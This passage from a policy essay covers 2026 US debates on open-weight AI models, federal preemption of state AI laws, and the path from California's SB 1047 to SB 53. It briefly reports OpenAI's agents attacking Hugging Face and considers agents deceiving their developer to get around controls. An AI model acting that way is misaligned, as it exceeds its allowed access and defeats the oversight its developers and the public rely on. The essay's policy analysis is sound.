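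The length of the delay depends partly on distillation. The House committees concluded that much of China's apparent progress comes from capabilities extracted from American models. If they are right, limits on distillation could lengthen the delay without restricting anyone's right to publish. The July letter's signatories object that distillation is a common and legitimate technique, and want the law to target only unlawful extraction.

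American businesses already rely on Chinese models. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, had used them for work such as customer assistance and coding. The committees compared this with the spread of the Chinese company Huawei's telecommunications equipment, which took years and billions of dollars to remove. The comparison is imperfect, since a company can run an open model on its own servers without sending data to China. But the committees found that a model's behaviour may differ in ways that ordinary tests miss, and running it privately doesn't solve that.

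Washington has so far not banned Chinese open-weight models. In July, Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, thought the administration seemed certain to put some Chinese firms on the Entity List, which restricts American exports to them. By mid-October it had not done so over open models, according to Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*. In early September Congress advanced the Open-Source AI Leadership Act, which would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones (The Star, *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race*, 2026). Uren also noted that Beijing was considering export restrictions on its own open models. Those restrictions would make American limits more effective, because fewer strong alternatives would remain.

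### Proposals short of a ban

Few prominent participants in the 2026 debate asked for a complete ban on open weights. In July, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that both companies were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. Critics, including David Sacks, said that scrutiny of these models could entrench the largest companies. Masnick (2026) notes that OpenAI and Google then signed the open letter a few days after its publication, but Anthropic did not.

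Amodei replied that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open weights as a category. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that he instead wanted tighter controls on chips for authoritarian governments, action against industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He rejected the letter's claim that openness helps defenders, at least in biology, where an attack might need only common materials and a defence could take years.

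Masnick thinks these proposals would remove what makes open models valuable. He has a point about testing, because the same rule can affect open and closed models differently. A closed model that could give instructions for making a pathogen might pass because its developer blocks dangerous requests and monitors customers. The same model with open weights should fail, because those protections disappear on release. Amodei's rule would therefore forbid some open releases while allowing equally capable closed ones. The difference in risk is real, but the rule would also strengthen companies that sell only closed models, including Anthropic.

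Some people who fear an AI takeover don't think restriction is worth the effort yet. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, which is neutral on the issue, argues that nobody knows how to make AI reliably safe, so amateurs are not undermining a solution that the big companies already have. If the companies did find one, their lead of about six months would give the world time to prepare. This argument applies better to loss of control than to deliberate misuse, and it depends on the lead lasting.

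Others would make the limits depend on the model. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) proposes a legal safe harbour for open weights, to give American developers more reason to publish. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) would tie the degree of openness to demonstrated safety. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* suggests that developers might eventually give the weights of the most advanced systems only to verified users for approved purposes, much as some medical databases do with their data. Restricting access this way would preserve much of the benefit for research, although one leak would make the weights public for good. It would do less for people who defend open weights because they distrust gatekeepers, since a company or an official would again decide who could use the model.

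## Whether federal law should override state AI laws

States wrote most of the binding American rules on AI, including California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Colorado's law on automated decisions. Several federal proposals would create national rules and preempt, or cancel, some of these state laws. Supporters of AI regulation united in 2025 against a preemption plan that offered them nothing in return, but divided in 2026 over one that offered strict federal rules for frontier models.

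### Floors and ceilings

Under the US Constitution, federal law prevails over state law. Congress can say in a statute which state laws it overrides (express preemption). Courts can also infer that a federal law overrides a state one, for instance when a company can't obey both (conflict preemption).

A federal floor sets a minimum and lets states go further. The federal minimum wage is $7.25 an hour, for example, and many states require more. A federal ceiling stops states from adding requirements. Under federal meat inspection law, for example, a state can't impose extra rules on how slaughterhouses operate.

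Suppose Congress gave developers 72 hours to report a serious AI incident, and one state gave them only 24. If the federal rule were a floor, developers would have to meet the 24-hour deadline in that state, but if it were a ceiling, they would have 72 hours everywhere. A state that allowed 15 days, as California normally does, would make no difference in either case, because developers would still have to meet the federal deadline.

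How much states lose under a ceiling also depends on how many subjects it covers and how long it lasts. A ceiling that covers only incident reports for frontier models would leave a state free to regulate children's chatbots, but one that covers all AI laws would not.

### Overriding state law without replacing it

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. The Senate's version instead tied some federal broadband funding to a state's agreement not to regulate AI. At the end of June, Ted Cruz and Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, agreed to shorten the period to five years and exempt laws on child safety and on artists' voices and likenesses, as long as those laws did not burden AI too heavily. Opponents replied that companies would use this condition to attack every exempt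 law. Blackburn soon abandoned the deal and proposed deleting the whole provision, and the Senate adopted her amendment 99 to 1.

Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, describes the moratorium as replacing state laws with "essentially nothing". No supporter of regulation stood to gain from the plan, so none had a reason to back it, which helps explain how an alliance that ran from Steve Bannon to Elizabeth Warren formed so quickly.

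By November, Republican lawmakers were circulating similar language again (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). Congress did not enact it, and on 11 December 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14365. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the order told the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of their federal broadband money.

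In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer-protection law, asked for comments on a draft policy statement. Under the draft's reasoning, federal law would implicitly override a state law like Colorado's wherever the two conflicted. Alan Butler, who runs the privacy organisation EPIC, has opposed both steps, arguing that neither the president nor the commission has the power to cancel state law.

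Butler is right that an executive order can't repeal a state law, and a court would probably give a policy statement little weight. But a threat can influence legislators before any judge rules. Colorado replaced its 2024 law while the lawsuit by xAI and the Justice Department was still pending. The lawsuit was only part of the reason, because the state's working group had agreed on the outline of a replacement before xAI sued.

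### What the June draft would have overridden

The Great American AI Act, which Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published as a draft on 4 June 2026, would override state laws for three years in exchange for a federal framework for frontier AI. Bullock considers that framework the best that anyone had publicly proposed. Obernolte had supported the 2025 moratorium and, according to Bullock, spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept preemption. Trahan agreed after Anthropic announced the hacking abilities of its Mythos model in April.

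The clause covered state laws "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". The sponsors' summary, Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary, Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*, lists exceptions for generally applicable laws, common-law remedies, and laws on the use or deployment of AI. Bullock thinks, for reasons that depend on the wording, that a court would apply the clause to much more than the three state laws on frontier developers, though a quick reading might suggest that it would cancel little else.

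The clause covered any AI model, however small. The draft also defined "development" as everything a developer does to a model before deployment. That includes choosing the goals of training, training and fine-tuning the model, and deciding whether it is safe or capable enough to release. So a state rule about almost any of a model's built-in behaviour could concern its development.

The word "specifically" was supposed to narrow this, but no existing preemption clause uses the phrase "specifically regulating", so lawyers have no direct precedent. Bullock places its breadth between that of two phrases courts already know. "Relating to" is very broad and covers any state law connected to the subject. "Expressly regulates", from the federal law on unsolicited email, is narrow because a court looks only at whether the state law names the forbidden subject. Bullock expects courts interpreting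 "specifically regulating" to ask what a state law does in practice.

His main example is *National Meat Association v. Harris*, a 2012 Supreme Court case. Federal law barred California from regulating slaughterhouses, so the state banned the sale of meat from pigs that could not walk. The court struck down the ban because it in effect regulated slaughterhouses. Allowing it would have let any state escape preemption by describing a rule on production as a rule on sales.

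A chatbot law could face the same objection. Suppose a state bans companion chatbots from encouraging children to harm themselves. If an operator can comply by adding a filter that blocks dangerous replies after release, the law regulates deployment and survives. If the evidence shows that only retraining the model works reliably, a court could treat the law as regulating development and strike it down. The outcome might then depend on expert testimony about how well filters work.

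The table gives Bullock's view of what the draft would have done to existing state laws.

| State law | What it requires | Effect of the June draft, according to Bullock |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, New York RAISE Act, Illinois SB 315 | Safety publications and incident reports from frontier developers, with audits in Illinois | Overridden |
| Texas's TRAIGA | Among other things, forbids developing AI with the intention of producing child sexual abuse material or illegal deepfakes | Almost certainly overridden |
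| California AB 2013 | Developers of generative AI must publish a summary of their training data | Almost certainly overridden |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Notices to people affected by automated decisions, and documentation from developers | Almost certainly overridden |
| California's privacy rules on automated decisions | Duties for businesses that use software to make significant decisions about people | Some almost certainly overridden |
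| Child-safety chatbot laws, such as Idaho's | Duties for companies that offer chatbots to children | Uncertain |

His reading of the Colorado law seems too sweeping, because the notice a retailer gives a job applicant looks like a rule on use, and the draft spared such rules. The duty to supply documentation is more open to preemption. The court cases he cites also involve federal statutes with broader preemption clauses, as he admits, and a judge might give more weight to the word "specifically".

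Other readers disagreed with him. DLA Piper, in *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, expected the state chatbot laws to survive and the three frontier laws to be at risk. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that the draft would not override even the frontier laws, which is hard to reconcile with the draft's wording. The uncertainty also hurt present-harm groups, because they could not tell which laws they would lose, and companies could have challenged the doubtful ones in court for most of the three years.

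Bullock worries more about laws that states had not yet passed. A three-year ban starting in late 2026 would have covered the legislative sessions of 2027, 2028 and 2029. He expects the risks of AI to become harder to deny in those years, so states might pass laws that were politically impossible in 2026.

### The bargain on offer

The June draft contained real gains for catastrophic-risk groups, most importantly a federal agency that could write detailed rules. Bullock cites Illinois SB 315, which requires audits to follow "generally accepted auditing standards" and auditors to be competent, but gives no agency explicit power to define either. Without official standards, he expects the most lenient auditors to win the business, and he later made the same prediction about Anthropic's bill. The June draft would have let CAISI, the federal testing body, license auditors, revoke licenses, and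 set minimum requirements for audits and conflicts of interest.

The same argument applies to published safety frameworks. Bullock says that xAI complies with California's law by publishing a short, general framework, and that California has no realistic way to demand a better one. The draft would have let the Commerce Department set a minimum quality for frameworks and would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI. Bullock considers this urgent because expertise takes years to build and only the federal government could manage a severe national-security risk from AI.

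These gains depended on officials who wanted to use their powers. Bullock concedes that the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, had shown little interest in AI safety. He still thinks the legal structure would be worth having, because a later official could use it, or Lutnick himself could after a frightening incident.

These gains would have come with losses for other supporters of regulation. The draft contained no child safety rules, yet it could have overridden some of the many that states had passed. Sacha Haworth, who runs the Tech Oversight Project, a group that campaigns against the power of large technology companies, told the Washington Examiner that the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling". She added that it traded away present and future laws on child safety, civil rights and consumer protection for nothing. Her criticism is unfair as a description of the whole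 bill, but close to accurate for the people those laws protect.

Unions would have received a little more. Trahan's summary describes a rule requiring employers that announce a mass layoff to disclose whether AI was a substantial factor and to estimate its share of the job losses. Most of the other labour provisions concerned surveys, forecasts and studies. The draft did not include the AFL-CIO's main demands, such as bargaining rights. Unions would probably have lost few existing state laws, because laws such as California's limit on dismissals by AI govern how employers use AI, and the draft did not override rules on use. But unions had won such protections from states and hardly any from Congress, so they had good reason to resist any precedent for federal control.

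The Alliance for Secure AI objected even though the bill dealt with its main concern. Brendan Steinhauser, the former Republican strategist who runs the group, praised the attempt at a bipartisan bill but told the Washington Examiner that "the states should continue to lead on AI protections". His objection is about which level of government should act, so better auditing rules would not necessarily change his view.

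Industry groups argue that companies need one set of rules. At a panel in Washington on 1 December, Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, gave the example of some state laws requiring companies to verify users' ages while others limit the personal information companies could use to do it (Keith 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). He also warned that small businesses may withdraw from states where compliance becomes too difficult.

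Conflicts of this kind are a serious problem for companies that run online services in every state, but they are a much weaker reason to override the frontier laws. Bullock describes the transparency provisions in California, New York and Illinois as substantially identical, so a developer that complies with one has done most of the work of complying with the others. State rules differ most on children, privacy and automated decisions, so a ceiling would help companies most in those areas. Those are also the rules that present-harm groups are least willing to lose.

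Bullock proposes what he calls one-to-one preemption, in which Congress would override a state law only by replacing it with a federal law on the same subject. Federal rules on audits and incident reports would replace the state versions, but states could keep regulating children's chatbots until Congress legislated on them. He defends this on practical grounds as well as on principle. Child-safety groups have political influence, and he sees no sense in provoking them over a bill that doesn't concern children. He judged that the June draft, as written, would do more harm than good.

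### Leicht's criticism of the groups that refused

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group that wants strong rules on frontier AI, criticised the draft and ran advertisements against Trahan. According to Leicht, in *The Flood*, the campaign linked preemption to civil-rights violations, murders and school shootings without discussing the bill's safety provisions, and one advertisement showed a candlelight vigil for dead children.

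Leicht, who liked the draft, thinks the safety groups made two defensible strategic choices. They believed that public concern about AI was growing and would make any later offer better. They had also committed to the broad alliance that defeated the 2025 moratorium. Its members include unions, child-safety groups and populists, and he thinks most of them would never trade state powers for narrow rules on frontier AI. The alliance could block a bill much more easily than it could agree on one.

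Trahan had accepted a difficult trade to get safety rules, and a safety group advertised against her. Leicht complains that members of Congress who care about AI safety but disagree with unions or privacy groups on other matters may conclude that it is better to say nothing. He also worries that Washington's few safety organisations all follow the same strategy, so nobody will have prepared another if it fails. He warns that the movement's champions may act "like three labor unions in a trenchcoat", and wants donors to prevent this by supporting several organisations with different politics.

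Much of this account rests on Leicht's reading of other people's motives. ARI could reply that a group that abandons its allies at the first good offer will have no allies next time. It could also say that it opposed this bill on its merits, and point out that Bullock, who shares its concern about catastrophic risk, also thought the bill should not pass unchanged.

Events since the summer suggest that delay got the groups better terms. The next version overrode far fewer state laws and gave the government the power to stop a dangerous model, which the June draft lacked. But Congress had still passed no federal law on frontier AI by early December. In the meantime, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and federal officials had to rely on improvised powers. If a serious accident happens before Congress acts, the better terms will have come too late. Leicht doubted that the June draft could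 have passed, though, so the groups may have given up less by waiting than this suggests.

### The narrower clause in the FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, seven weeks after the draft. It kept the draft's frontier rules and dropped most of the rest. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026), Scott Peters, a California Democrat, said he had backed the June draft so that its sponsors could develop a better bill. He credited researchers and civil-society advocates with the improvements.

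| | June draft | FRONTIER Act as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| State laws overridden | Laws "specifically regulating" the development of any AI model | New duties for AI developers on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting |
| Duration | Three years | No expiry date |
| Laws protecting children | No separate exemption | Exempt |
| Power to stop a model | None | Emergency orders |
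| Whistleblowers | Protection for staff who report violations of federal AI law | None |
| Workers | Disclosure of AI's role in mass layoffs, plus studies | None |

*Section-by-Section Summary, FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) describes the preemption clause in Section 9 as matching preemption to the functions the Act takes over, and names SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315 as the laws it targets. This is close to Bullock's one-to-one rule. States may still pass general laws, regulate organisations that deploy AI, protect children and set rules for their own purchases of AI. The other laws in the earlier table would probably survive, since none of them is mainly about catastrophic risk.

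States would also keep more power over frontier models than the arguments about preemption suggest. They could apparently still make a developer liable for a catastrophe, or forbid the release of a model that poses an unreasonable risk, as the first version of the RAISE Act did. They could not require a licence, because section 9 preempts any rule that aims to reduce catastrophic risk by making developers get approval before release. The bill's exclusivity clause for emergency orders limits only federal officials, whereas Anthropic's October draft would also have limited the states. A developer could still argue in court that a state ban conflicts with the federal scheme.

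States could no longer write these rules, but they too would gain some power to enforce them. A state attorney general could opt in to receive developers' reports and sue for penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. If the US attorney general sued over the same violation, the state's case would have to wait.

The text of Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) is less precise than the summary in at least three places:

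- **Incident reports.** The transparency and audit provisions refer to catastrophic risk throughout. One part of the provision on incidents covers reports of "safety or security incidents involving an AI model" and lists the failure of a safety measure as an example, with no minimum level of harm.
- **Developers.** The clause protects anyone who builds or trains an AI model, even for internal use, and does not require the model to be a frontier model.
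- **"New" duties.** The clause bars states from enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations". If "new" means new after Congress acts, SB 53 might survive, although the sponsors named it as a target.

A state might pass a law requiring makers of medical AI, such as a small company that sells software for diagnosing cancer from scans, to report errors that injure patients. The law is aimed at AI developers, so it is not a general law. It binds the maker, so the exemption for rules on deployers does not help, and most of the patients are adults. Read literally, section 9 could cancel the law, even though the software has nothing to do with catastrophic risk and the FRONTIER Act would not require the company to report anything. A court might avoid this result because the section's heading refers to "Frontier AI incident reporting". But the state would have to win that argument, and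 a short amendment would make it unnecessary.

### Whether the narrower clause won anyone over

Bullock predicted that an overwhelming majority of the AI safety community would support the bill or become neutral if its sponsors showed clearly that they were overriding only the frontier laws. He expected the same of several other opponents, including child-safety advocates.

ARI's position softened considerably from the month before, when it had advertised against Trahan. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, its president, Brad Carson, was pleased that the sponsors had addressed some of the concerns about the June draft, and thanked them for their attention to the subject. He still set out several objections.

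He objected that preemption would take effect immediately, while the federal system of private auditors would take years to build. The bill's deadlines support him. The Under Secretary for AI Security would have 180 days to write the licensing rules for IVOs. Once the first suitable IVO was licensed, a very large developer would have up to a year to hire one. If licensing took three months, almost 21 months could pass before any developer had to hire an IVO, and the first report might come half a year after that. The gap for incident reports would be shorter, because the Under Secretary would have 180 days to create a channel for them. Until then, developers might have no state or federal office to report most incidents to. The bill's separate yearly audit does not depend on IVO licences, so it could begin earlier.

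Carson also objected that the preemption clause never expires. In this respect the July bill was worse for the states than the June draft. With an expiry date, companies that want preemption have to return to Congress and renegotiate, whereas without one, supporters of stricter rules have to persuade Congress to reopen the law. Both arrangements have drawbacks for a group worried about catastrophe. The June draft would have blocked a wide range of state laws during three years when AI may change very quickly, while FRONTIER would block a much smaller range permanently.

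His objection about drafting, which the medical example illustrates, was that courts might apply the clause to safety laws for patients and consumers.

The June draft protected employees who reported violations of federal AI law, with reinstatement and double back pay for victims of retaliation. Bullock thought this too weak, since a dangerous project can be legal, and Trahan's office had signalled that it might strengthen the section. Instead, the July bill dropped it. ARI's complaint that the bill gave whistleblowers no avenue to report a violation needs some qualification, because any member of the public, including an employee, could report a critical safety incident confidentially to the Under Secretary. But the bill doesn't protect employees whose employers find out that they reported. State whistleblower protections such as California's would probably survive, because section 9 covers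 developers' disclosures, not their treatment of staff.

Carson's remaining objection was to the bill's federal standard itself. The test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and the developer makes that judgment before release. A one-to-one clause would not satisfy someone who thinks the federal rules are too weak to replace the state ones.

There is little public evidence that anyone else changed sides. The six House members who sponsored the bill in July had all backed the June draft, according to the list in Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026), so the narrower clause brought in no new sponsor at the start. LegiScan's *US HB9925* showed the bill still waiting in the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September. Unions, child-safety groups and the Alliance for Secure AI had not visibly changed sides either. Their silence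 might mean that the exemptions had satisfied them, or that they saw no need to fight a bill that was not advancing.

This supports Bullock's prediction only weakly, but it was not a clean test. He had required a clearly one-to-one clause, while section 9 is permanent, immediate and loosely drafted. The politics had also changed. The attack on Hugging Face was in the news the week the bill appeared, and Erin Houchin, a Republican sponsor, cited it as a reason to act. Supporters who expected public concern to keep growing had a reason to wait for a still better offer, even if this one was fair.

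### From a ceiling to a floor

Such an offer came after the Democrats won the November elections. On 19 November Trahan published a revised summary that called for "floor preemption", Broadband Breakfast reported. The federal bill would override state laws that protect people less than it does and leave more protective ones in place. This is a much larger concession to the states than the July clause, because they could keep strengthening their frontier laws.

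A federal floor, which would override only weaker state laws, would remove most of companies' reason to want preemption. A developer that already has to meet the federal standard gains very little from overriding a weaker state law. Obernolte built the bipartisan bill on a promise of one national standard, and a floor would let each state set a stricter one.

Legislators would also have to decide who judges whether a state law is "more protective". Numerical requirements are easy to compare, since a 24-hour deadline is stricter than a 72-hour one, but some rules protect people in one way and expose them in another. For example, FRONTIER lets developers remove details from published reports to protect public safety. A state that required full publication would give the public more information but might also give attackers useful instructions. The age-verification laws that Schruers described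 pose the same problem, since checking identities to protect children reduces everyone's privacy. Butler's alternative is for Congress to match the strongest state protections and leave courts to settle direct conflicts through ordinary conflict preemption. This avoids a general test of protectiveness, but companies would not know which state laws survived until somebody sued.

At the December panel, Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative from Utah, proposed that states deal with children's online safety, deepfakes and fraud, and that the federal government deal with catastrophic risks that cross state lines. Section 9 divides the subjects in almost the same way. But Fiefia also plans to reintroduce a Utah bill that would make AI companies publish safety protocols and report incidents, two of the subjects that section 9 would take away from the states. He criticised the three-year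 preemption clause in the June draft, calling three years "a lifetime in AI". The July bill would have bound Utah for longer.

Sponsors of any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will have to start again. The new Democratic majorities can insist on a floor, meaning federal minimum rules that states can exceed, but *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026) points out that their bill would still have to survive a veto. The White House has asked for a national standard that limits what states can do, whereas a bill with a floor would make federal rules stricter and leave the strictest state laws in force.

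## Which disputes can be bargained over

Between June and November 2026 the sponsors of the federal frontier bill narrowed its preemption clause, and one of them then proposed a federal minimum standard that states could exceed. Over the same months the bill's definition of catastrophic risk stayed almost identical to California's. The stable list of harms fits the advocacy coalition framework, but so much movement on which level of government should act does not, because the framework classes both issues as basic positions.

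### What the framework predicts

The framework's main predictions are that allies agree on the policy core and that people under pressure give up secondary aspects first. If these hold, a bill's sponsor would trade away a fine or a reporting deadline well before the bill's purpose.

Weible and Nohrstedt list further predictions about who changes position and when. Government agencies usually take more moderate positions than the interest groups on their side. Opponents learn from each other most readily when their conflict is neither trivial nor bitter, when there are accepted data on the question, and when experts from both sides meet in a prestigious forum that follows professional norms. Even if the opponents don't change their positions, new information may persuade a "policy broker", someone whose main aim is a workable settlement.

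The evidence for this is mixed. A 1991 study by Jenkins-Smith, Gilbert St. Clair and Brian Woods examined testimony given to Congress between 1969 and 1987 on offshore oil leasing. Oil companies and environmental groups mostly stayed on their own sides, and the witnesses who shifted were mainly government agencies. A 2006 study of Danish pharmacy policy found that opponents learned from each other on secondary matters, as the framework predicts, but also on the policy core, which it does not predict.

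Jonathan Pierce and colleagues (2017) reviewed 161 applications of the framework published between 2007 and 2014, about twice as many as an earlier review had found for the previous two decades. The total shows that the framework is popular, but not how often its predictions hold, because a researcher can use it to describe a conflict without testing whether people give up details first. Much of this work also concerns opponents who fought for a decade or more, while the disputes among supporters of AI regulation are mostly between allies, and few began before 2023.

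### Four tests

Nobody can observe a group's beliefs directly, but its conduct is public. Four questions help to show whether it would bargain over a point.

| Question | Answer that suggests room to bargain | How the answer can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Has the group backed a bill with a weaker version of what it wants? | Yes | It may take half now and come back for the rest |
| Does it name the point as a condition of its support? | No | Groups gain by calling everything a condition |
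| Can the parties split the difference? | Yes, because the point is a number, a date or a list | Some numbers matter so little that moving them concedes nothing |
| Does its position move when the facts change? | Yes | It may have moved because the politics changed |

A group that flatly opposes one bill may still be willing to bargain over the next. In August 2024, the California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert* (2024) told legislators that "no amount of fine-tuning" could fix SB 1047. A year later, the Chamber's lobbyist was "opposed unless amended" to the successor bill, SB 53, which means the Chamber could name changes that would end its opposition. SB 53 was much milder, so the Chamber may not have been bluffing in 2024.

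Negotiators can often turn the third question from a yes-or-no question into one of degree, as European legislators did when they divided general-purpose models into two tiers.

### How SB 1047 became SB 53

Legislators weakened Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 considerably before it reached Governor Newsom. The version that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) examined in June would have created a state division to accredit auditors. From 2028, a developer would have needed a certificate from one of these auditors before releasing a covered model. The committee's staff insisted that the bill created no licensing regime. This was strictly true because the auditors would have been private, but in practice the certificate would have worked like a license. By August, legislators had removed the division and replaced the certificate with a yearly audit that could not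 hold up a release. They had also softened the developer's basic duty from giving "reasonable assurance" against catastrophe to taking "reasonable care".

Newsom (2024) vetoed the bill on 29 September. He argued that a model's size is a poor guide to its danger. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data, and so put strict standards on even the most basic functions of a large model. He wanted rules based on evidence of what AI systems can do. But he rejected the claim that there was no problem to solve, and accepted that a California-only approach might be warranted if Congress did nothing.

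He then convened a working group led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Li had publicly opposed SB 1047. In its June 2025 report, the group favoured transparency, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and outside evaluation.

Wiener began SB 53 in early 2025, before the working group reported, with the two least disputed parts of the old bill, protection for whistleblowers and a plan for a public computing cluster called CalCompute. The Senate passed that version 37 to 0 in May. Wiener added the publication duties after the report came out, and Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. The table compares the final texts of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) and *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025).

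| Provision | SB 1047 as passed | SB 53 as signed |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More than 10^26 operations and $100 million in compute, plus costly fine-tuned versions | More than 10^26 operations; full duties only for developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue |
| Harms covered | Mass casualties from listed causes, $500 million in damage, or other grave harms of similar severity | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, in one incident; loss of control added to the causes |
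| Safety plan | Published protocol, with a duty of reasonable care | Published framework that the developer must follow; no duty of care |
| Release | Forbidden if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No ban |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut down models it controls | Dropped |
| Outside audit | Yearly from 2026 | Dropped; developer describes its use of outside evaluators |
| Computing companies | Must identify customers who could train a covered model, and be able to cut them off | Dropped |
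| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Whistleblowers | Employees, contractors and unpaid advisers | Only employees who work on the risk of serious incidents |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the model's training compute cost, then 30% for later violations | $1 million per violation |
| Updating the definitions | State agency, by regulation | Department of Technology recommends; legislature decides |
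| CalCompute | Included | Included |

SB 53 dropped nearly everything in SB 1047 that would have let the state or an auditor constrain a developer's decisions. It kept the purpose, the compute threshold, the duty to publish, incident reporting, some whistleblower protection, and CalCompute. Mowshowitz, a supporter of SB 1047, responded to the veto in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* by arguing that the bill had mostly told companies to have a safety policy, publish it and follow it. That would mean SB 53 kept most of the older bill, which seems too generous to SB 53 because SB 1047 also had a standard against which a court could find a policy inadequate.

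SB 53's fines are smaller than SB 1047's would have been, but easier to incur. The hypothetical giant in the section on compute thresholds trained its newest model with 5 × 10^26 operations, which would cost about $350 million at Heim and Koessler's prices. SB 1047 would have allowed a fine of up to $35 million for a first violation and $105 million for a later one. SB 53 allows $1 million, less than the company earns in an hour. But SB 1047's fine would have applied only if the violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, whereas under SB 53 a large developer can be fined just for breaking its own published framework.

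SB 53 also imposes duties that the 2024 bill did not. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. Developers of any size must not make misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their frontier models.

### The last round of cuts

The final bargaining over SB 53 took place in late summer 2025. The *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53 (September 5, 2025)* lists the changes legislators made to meet opponents' concerns. They raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. They dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, which they had added only in July. They also removed the attorney general's power to adjust which developers the bill covered, and excluded contractors from the whistleblower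 rules.

One of the less conspicuous changes may have mattered most. Legislators narrowed several categories of "critical safety incident" to events that cause harm, so a loss of control now counts only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 hurt nobody, so OpenAI would probably have had to report it under SB 53 only if its agents had deceived the company to get around its controls, in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk. The definition determines whether the state learns about the kind of event the law is meant to catch, even though it looks like a secondary aspect.

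In CalMatters' hearing transcript, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025), Adam Billen of Encode told legislators that these amendments came from negotiations with the governor's administration and other interested parties. That fits the framework's idea of a policy broker. Newsom could block any bill he disliked, had said he wanted one, and had created a forum of respected academics. But the forum does not fully explain the outcome, since the working group had spoken well of outside evaluation and the final bill still lost its audits.

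SB 53 also leaves most of the objections in the veto message unanswered. It keeps the same compute threshold, takes no account of how people use a model, and doesn't cover small, specialised models. Someone who had taken the message literally would have written a law on high-risk uses, closer to Colorado's. The duties changed far more than the scope. One explanation is that a crude threshold does little harm when the duties it triggers are light, which is also how Heim and Koessler defend thresholds. Another is that Newsom had reasons he didn't publish. Either way, the veto message was a poor guide to what he would sign.

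### Who joined and who left

Encode and Economic Security California Action, which campaigns on economic inequality, sponsored both SB 1047 and SB 53. The Center for AI Safety's campaigning arm sponsored only SB 1047, and the Secure AI Project replaced it as a sponsor of SB 53. Anthropic, which had asked for major changes to SB 1047, sent a lobbyist to speak for SB 53. In CalMatters' *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk*, the company said it would prefer federal rules but that powerful AI "won't wait for consensus in Washington". OpenAI opposed SB 53 and argued for a national policy.

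Present-harm groups supported both bills, although neither dealt with their main concerns. In September 2024 SAG-AFTRA, the National Organization for Women and Fund Her each wrote to Newsom in favour of SB 1047, according to The Verge's *Actors union and women's groups push Gavin Newsom to sign AI safety* (2024). The actors' own concerns about AI were faked images and digital replicas, which the bill did not directly address. The Senate Rules Committee (2025) listed the state federation of labour, the service workers' union SEIU and Common Sense Media among SB 53's supporters.

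SAG-AFTRA and the Center for AI Safety are missing from that list, but this is poor evidence that they had turned against the bill. The list also omits Anthropic, whose lobbyist testified in support two days later, and does not name OpenAI among the bill's opponents.

CalCompute, the public computing cluster planned in the bill, probably helped to hold these groups together. Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action told the committee that Stanford had about 300 of the specialised chips needed for large models, while Microsoft had 1.8 million. Her organisation wanted public access to computing power regardless of its view on extinction risk. The bill also gave unions three of the 14 seats on the body that would plan the cluster. A separate benefit like this lets a group join a coalition without changing its priorities, and the other members give up little. The CalCompute part of the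 law will not take effect until the legislature funds the planning.

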